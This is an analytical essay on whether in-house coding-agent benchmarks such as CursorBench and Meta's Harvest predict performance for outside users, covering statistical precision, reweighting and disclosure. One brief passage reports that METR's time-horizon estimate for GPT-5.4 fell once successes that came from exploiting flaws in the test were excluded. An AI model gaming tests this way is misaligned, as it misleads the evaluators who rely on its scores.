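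## Do the scores carry over to outsiders, and can the skew be corrected?

An evaluation built from staff usage can still be accurate for outsiders if models do about as well on outsiders' work, or at least rank in the same order. Developers have published little evidence on this. Cursor has made the most direct claim, based on a comparison of CursorBench with results from its live users.

### Agreement with Cursor's live users

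Cursor runs experiments on live traffic, giving different users different versions of the agent. In one, it removed a tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. Jain reports that model rankings on CursorBench match the results of such experiments more closely than rankings on public tests do.

This is useful evidence because the live users include customers as well as staff. If a ranking based on the engineers' tasks also holds for customers, the engineers' habits probably don't distort it much.

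But Jain's post doesn't give enough detail to judge how close the match is. It describes the live measures only as "high-level proxies of agent outcomes", covering both the interaction and the quality of the output. It doesn't name them, explain how Cursor combined them or say how many users they cover. The choice matters because some measures are ambiguous. For example, a user may send fewer follow-up messages because the agent got the code right or because the user gave up.

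The comparison also covers few models. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* lists nine on Cursor's chart. If CursorBench and the live measures had a correlation of 0.8 across nine models, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.96. Chance alone could therefore make CursorBench match the live results better than a public test does.

CursorBench and the live users both run models in Cursor's harness. A model that suits the harness will do well in both settings, so the match between them is little evidence of how models perform for developers who use a different one.

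A builder can create such a match without meaning to. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds tests from a team's past code changes. The system accepts a test only if models known to be stronger score higher on it; otherwise, it repairs the test and checks it again. The paper warns that a test could pass this check because of quirks in those particular models. If Cursor had revised CursorBench until it agreed with the live measures, the agreement would be weaker evidence that the test works. Cursor hasn't said that it did this.

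### The same models on other tests

Cursor's Composer 2 report gives scores for ten models on CursorBench and two public tests. Cursor ran nearly all of them in its own harness, so differences between harnesses explain little of the disagreement between the tests. The table shows each model's rank on each test.

| Model | CursorBench-3 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
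| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Composer 1.5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Composer 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The rank correlation between CursorBench and each public test is nearly 0.9, so either public test would have given an outsider much the same rough order of these models. Even if live results had matched CursorBench's order perfectly, their rank correlation with SWE-bench Multilingual would still have been 0.87. For these ten models, CursorBench could therefore be at most modestly better at predicting what users experience.

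All three of Cursor's models rank higher on CursorBench than on either public test. A home advantage would produce this pattern, but most of the differences are a single place, and Composer 2 missed fourth place on SWE-bench Multilingual by 0.1 points.

Meta's in-house test, Harvest, can be compared with Cursor's, CursorBench. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.7 points on CursorBench, but Opus 4.6 came first on Harvest, with GPT-5.4 within about a point. Chance could explain the disagreement, but an outsider who chose GPT-5.4 because of its clear lead at Cursor would have found no such lead at Meta.

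Rankings can change even between similar projects. *ISO-Bench* (2026) tested agents on speeding up vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models. Claude Code had the highest success rate on vLLM but was near the bottom on SGLang. It usually solved problems differently from the human engineers, which worked well on vLLM and badly on SGLang. Agents that stayed close to the human solutions did worse on vLLM and better on SGLang. A company that tested agents only on the program it maintained would have chosen the wrong agent for the other.

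### One model on company and public tasks

Lu and colleagues used the same method to build CropEnterprise from one company's sessions and CropChat from public ones. When they ran GPT-5.6 Terra on both, it solved a smaller share of the company's tasks in all three harnesses.

| Harness | Company tasks | Public tasks | Gap | Gap if only the tests count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 20.8% | 26.4% | 5.6 points | 5.7 points |
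| Pi | 17.3% | 26.0% | 8.7 points | 7.9 points |
| OpenCode | 15.5% | 25.2% | 9.7 points | 4.3 points |

The last column leaves out the code-quality check and uses only runs that finished in time. More than half of the gap in OpenCode comes from that check.

Chance could explain much of the rest. With 56 company tasks, the 95% margin of error on a score is about ten points in either direction. The full gaps are about 1.0, 1.7 and 2.0 times their standard errors, and researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they call a difference statistically significant. The results from the three harnesses also aren't independent, because all three used the same tasks.

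If the gap is real, it could have several causes. The company tasks come from one large TypeScript repository and are mostly bug fixes, while the public ones come from 61 repositories in 14 languages. Terra may also have seen some of the public code in training. Task size could matter too, since Lu and colleagues found that solve rates within the public repositories fell as the accepted changes and the task descriptions got longer. Comparing the company's tasks with public TypeScript tasks of a similar kind and size would control for some of these differences.

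The harnesses finished in the same order on both sets, with Codex first and OpenCode last. With three harnesses, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the order carries over. The comparison used only one model, so it provides no evidence about whether a ranking of models would carry over.

It does show that an in-house score doesn't always overstate a model's ability. An outsider who took Terra's 15.5% in OpenCode as a measure of its general ability would have underestimated how well it does on public projects.

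### How precise is a score from 132 tasks?

A reader needs to know how precisely a score measures the builder's own work before asking whether it holds elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on Harvest with 58.2%, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 well behind. Jha and colleagues show each model's lowest and highest results from its three runs, which indicates how much a score changes when a model repeats the same tasks, but not how much it would change with a different 132 tasks from the same engineers.

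For a solve rate of 58%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks is

1.96 · √(0.58 · 0.42 / 132) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 percentage points either way. The solve rate over all similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%. Averaging three runs makes the true margin slightly smaller, because it removes some of the chance variation within each task.

This calculation treats the 132 tasks as independent, but tasks from the same engineer often concern the same code and have similar wording. An agent that solves one is more likely to solve the others. If each engineer supplies *m* tasks and the results within an engineer's tasks have a correlation of *ρ*, the margin grows by a factor of

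√(1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

Suppose that 33 engineers supplied four tasks each, with a correlation of 0.2. The margin grows by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.26, from about 8 points to about 11. The 132 tasks contain as much information as 83 independent ones. If five engineers had supplied all the tasks, the margin would be about 21 points. The correlation and the numbers of engineers are assumptions, since Jha and colleagues don't say how many people wrote Harvest's requests.

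This error also affects a manager choosing a model for all of Meta's engineers, because the sample includes only some of them. Adding tasks from new engineers would reduce the error much more than adding tasks from the same few.

#### Why comparisons are more precise than scores

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose that two models attempt the same 132 tasks with these results:

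| | Second model solves it | Second model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First model solves it | 58 tasks | 20 tasks |
| First model fails | 8 tasks | 46 tasks |

The first model scores 59% and the second 50%, a gap of about 9 points. If each had attempted its own random set of 132 tasks, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 points, and the first model might have scored higher just because its tasks were easier. But both attempted the same tasks, so a task easy enough for both to pass or hard enough for both to fail doesn't affect the gap. The gap depends only on the 28 tasks that one model passed and the other failed.

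Write *d* for the share of tasks on which the models disagree, Δ for the gap and *n* for the number of tasks. The standard error of the gap is

√((*d* − Δ²) / *n*)

Here *d* is 0.21 and Δ is 0.09, so the standard error is 3.9 points and the margin of error is 7.7 points. The 9-point gap is now larger than chance would normally produce. A builder can publish the four counts in a table like this without revealing any code.

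Even a paired comparison can't separate Harvest's top three models. If two models disagreed on 20% of tasks, it would take about 7,700 tasks to show that a one-point gap between them was not due to chance. Jha and colleagues sensibly advise against choosing among the three on their scores alone.

Pairing shows more precisely which model is better at the developer's kind of work, but it doesn't correct a skewed sample, so that model may still be the worse choice for other kinds of work.

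### Reweighting the tasks

If a builder knows how its tasks differ from outsiders' work, it can correct part of the skew by reweighting, or recomputing the score so that each kind of task counts in proportion to its share of the target population's work. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the in-house tasks are in X, a language few other companies use, and 40% are in Python. Outside users do 10% of their work in X and 90% in Python.

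| Model | Solve rate in X | Solve rate in Python | In-house score | Reweighted score for outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 65% | 56% | 63.5% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 52% | 67% |

Model A's in-house score is 0.6 · 50 + 0.4 · 65 = 56%. For outsiders, the same two solve rates give 0.1 · 50 + 0.9 · 65 = 63.5%. A leads B by four points in-house but trails it by 3.5 points for outsiders. On the same test results, A is the better choice for the developer's staff and B is the better choice for outsiders.

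Reweighting makes the score less precise, because most of the weight falls on the smaller group of tasks. In a test of 132 tasks, the 53 Python tasks would determine 90% of the reweighted score. The margin of error on A's score would rise from about 8 points to about 12, as if the test had only 65 tasks, so B's 3.5-point lead could easily be due to chance. With so few tasks, outsiders would know that A's in-house lead was a poor reason to choose it, but they wouldn't know whether B was better.

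Reweighting won't correct the 65% if the outsiders' Python tasks are harder or easier than the staff's. Dividing the tasks more finely would help, but splitting 132 tasks among five languages and six kinds of work would leave only about four in each group.

Computing the weights also requires knowing what tasks outsiders do. Collections such as SWE-chat and the Copilot traces give some idea of the mix, but a developer would first have to sort those tasks and its own into the same categories.

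#### Work that the test leaves out

Reweighting can't correct for a kind of work that has no tasks in the test. The weight for each kind is its share of the outside work divided by its share of the test, so the weight is undefined when the test's share is zero. Meta's filters remove all documentation requests, for example, so no reweighting of Harvest's results could produce a score that includes documentation.

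The builder can still calculate how much the missing work could change the overall scores. Suppose that documentation makes up 20% of the outsiders' work and that the reweighted scores above describe the other 80%. If A failed every documentation task, its overall solve rate would be 0.8 · 63.5%, or about 51%. If it solved them all, the rate would be about 71%. B's rate would be between about 54% and 74%.

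The ranges overlap, so the test can't show which model is better for these users. A would be better if its solve rate on documentation tasks were more than 14 points higher than B's. Someone who knows both models might think that unlikely, but they would be relying on evidence from outside the test. The only way to fully fix this is to collect some documentation tasks and find a way to grade them.

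### Finding tasks elsewhere

If the tasks came from several companies, the scores would depend less on one company's code, languages and habits. *SWE-Bench Pro* comes closest among the public tests. Besides its 731 public tasks, it has 276 from startups' private repositories, which it can't release for legal reasons, but it publishes the results. A group of companies could likewise keep their staff's requests private and publish the results, and each could check whether models ranked the same on its own tasks as on the other companies' tasks.

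The obstacles are mostly legal and practical. Each company has to let someone run outside models on its code, and each codebase needs a working test environment. The companies that agree may also be unusual. Startups that share their code with researchers aren't a random sample of employers, and neither is Cursor, so a bank may not find results from either useful.

DeepSWE spreads its tasks even more widely, though it uses open-source code. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, so no single codebase can influence the score much. Its builder, Datacurve, has the tasks written from scratch and never submits the solutions to the projects, which keeps the answers out of the public code that models train on. But this also means the tasks don't come from anything an engineer actually asked for.

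#### Outside authors

A builder can instead pay outsiders to write the tasks. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues at Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects, so Cognition's staff didn't have to guess what an acceptable change would look like.

These authors have their own preferences. In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new logging function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. Users would see the same text, but the solution fails because the code would break if someone later changed where the function sends its output. Many companies would accept the solution anyway. Outside authors therefore replace the selection effect of one company's staff with that of people who maintain well-known projects and care a lot about clean code.

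The builder also keeps some influence, since a Cognition researcher reviews every task and Cognition makes a coding agent, Devin. Each of the 150 tasks took more than 40 hours, for a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Meta's automatic method needs far less human time per task, so it can replace old tasks much more often.

### Newer tasks and cleaner training data

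An evaluation can guard against memorised answers by using only work that engineers did after the model's training data ended, but this doesn't remove the model's familiarity with the code. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected new issues from public projects, including some projects already in SWE-bench. The best agent solved 22.96% of the tasks from the SWE-bench projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with the SWE-bench projects would produce a difference like this, but it is small enough to be chance.

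Using only tasks newer than a model's training data also leaves few tasks. If a company collected 132 tasks evenly over a year and a model's training data ended two months before the last of them, only 22 would qualify. At a solve rate near one half, the margin of error would be about 21 points. A fair comparison has to use the same tasks for every model, so it can include only tasks newer than the most recent training data of any model compared.

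Excluding the builder's repositories from training takes less work, because it needs no new tasks. Cursor has done this for later models since its codebase accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data. Exclusion keeps the model from becoming familiar with the code, which would have helped the builder's engineers, but the model can still be familiar with the harness and the way the staff write requests. Outsiders also usually have to trust the builder that the exclusion worked.

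#### The cost of changing the test

When a builder replaces tasks, it becomes harder to tell whether models have improved. Jha and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks the same across updates so that readers can compare models on those tasks. The risk of contamination grows as these tasks age, so the builder eventually has to retire them.

Even a small update to a benchmark can change how models rank. In CursorBench 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Of the 37 combinations of model and effort setting listed for both versions 4.0 and 4.1, one fell by 4.9 points and another rose by 3.6. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 3.9 points ahead of Grok 4.7 to 2.2 points behind it.

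Six of the eight Grok entries rose after the update, compared with six of the 29 others. Grok belongs to Cursor's parent company, so readers may wonder whether the update favoured it. The longer time limit would also raise Grok's scores if it had often run out of time before, and Gemini 4 Argon gained at its higher settings too. Because Cursor changed the tasks and the time limit together, outsiders can't separate their effects. Running the old tasks with the new limit would show how much of the change came from the extra time.

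### Outside runs

Outsiders might take a score more seriously if someone other than the builder had measured it, but another organisation can publish a score without measuring it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it copies its CursorBench results from Cursor's table, so any mistake in Cursor's runs would appear on both sites.

An independent tester could choose which models and settings to include, check the grading, and report failures that the builder might prefer to leave out. It might also be able to fill gaps in the table by scoring models that Cursor can't. OpenAI decided to end Cursor's direct access, but IDC reports that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own accounts.

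An outside tester would still be using the developer's tasks, so their run can confirm a score but doesn't make it more representative. The developer would also have to show private code to another organisation.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) avoids that problem by publishing everything. Tencent's team made the tasks by rewriting real code changes and business situations as short, informal requests, so that a web search for the text won't lead to the original discussion. Anyone can inspect the tasks and rerun them in either of two harnesses. A reader at another company could remove the tasks that don't resemble their own work and recompute the scores. But public tasks can enter the training data of later models, so the scores become less trustworthy over time. A company whose tasks contain private code usually can't publish them.

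### What builders could disclose

Builders that can't share their tasks can still describe them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators state what claim a test is meant to support, what the tasks involve, which model and harness they tested, and how much time and compute the agent had. It also asks them to report their checks for contamination, broken tasks and cheating.

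These details can change how a reader understands a result. In an example from the playbook, METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test.

The right setup also depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. OpenAI recommends giving models the same tasks, scoring and budget when comparing them, but using the strongest realistic harness and budget when measuring how much a model can do. CursorBench is set up for comparing models, so its scores may understate what some models can do in another harness.

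OpenAI's list doesn't include the number of people whose work supplied the tasks. That number matters more for an in-house evaluation than for most other tests. The table shows what Cursor and Meta have published about some of the facts an outsider would need.

| Information | CursorBench | Harvest | What a reader could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | Not published | 132 | Estimate the margin of error |
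| Number of contributors, and tasks from each | Not published | Not published | Adjust the margin for similar tasks from the same person |
| Mix of tasks | Kinds of work, without shares | Shares by language and kind of work | Compare the mix with their own work |
| Solve rate for each kind of task | Not published | Not published | Reweight the score |
| Overlap with training data | Disclosed for Grok 4.5 | Code described as unseen by the models | Judge whether familiarity could have raised a score |

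Cursor could easily publish the number of tasks and contributors without revealing any code. Solve rates for each kind of task need more care, because a single lucky run can change a rate by many percentage points when there are only a few tasks of that kind. A builder should therefore publish the number of tasks beside each rate.

Information about training data is harder to provide. Cursor can search its own models' training data, but neither Cursor nor Meta can search another developer's. Both companies can still publish the dates of their tasks, which would let each developer check whether its training data ended before the engineers did the work.
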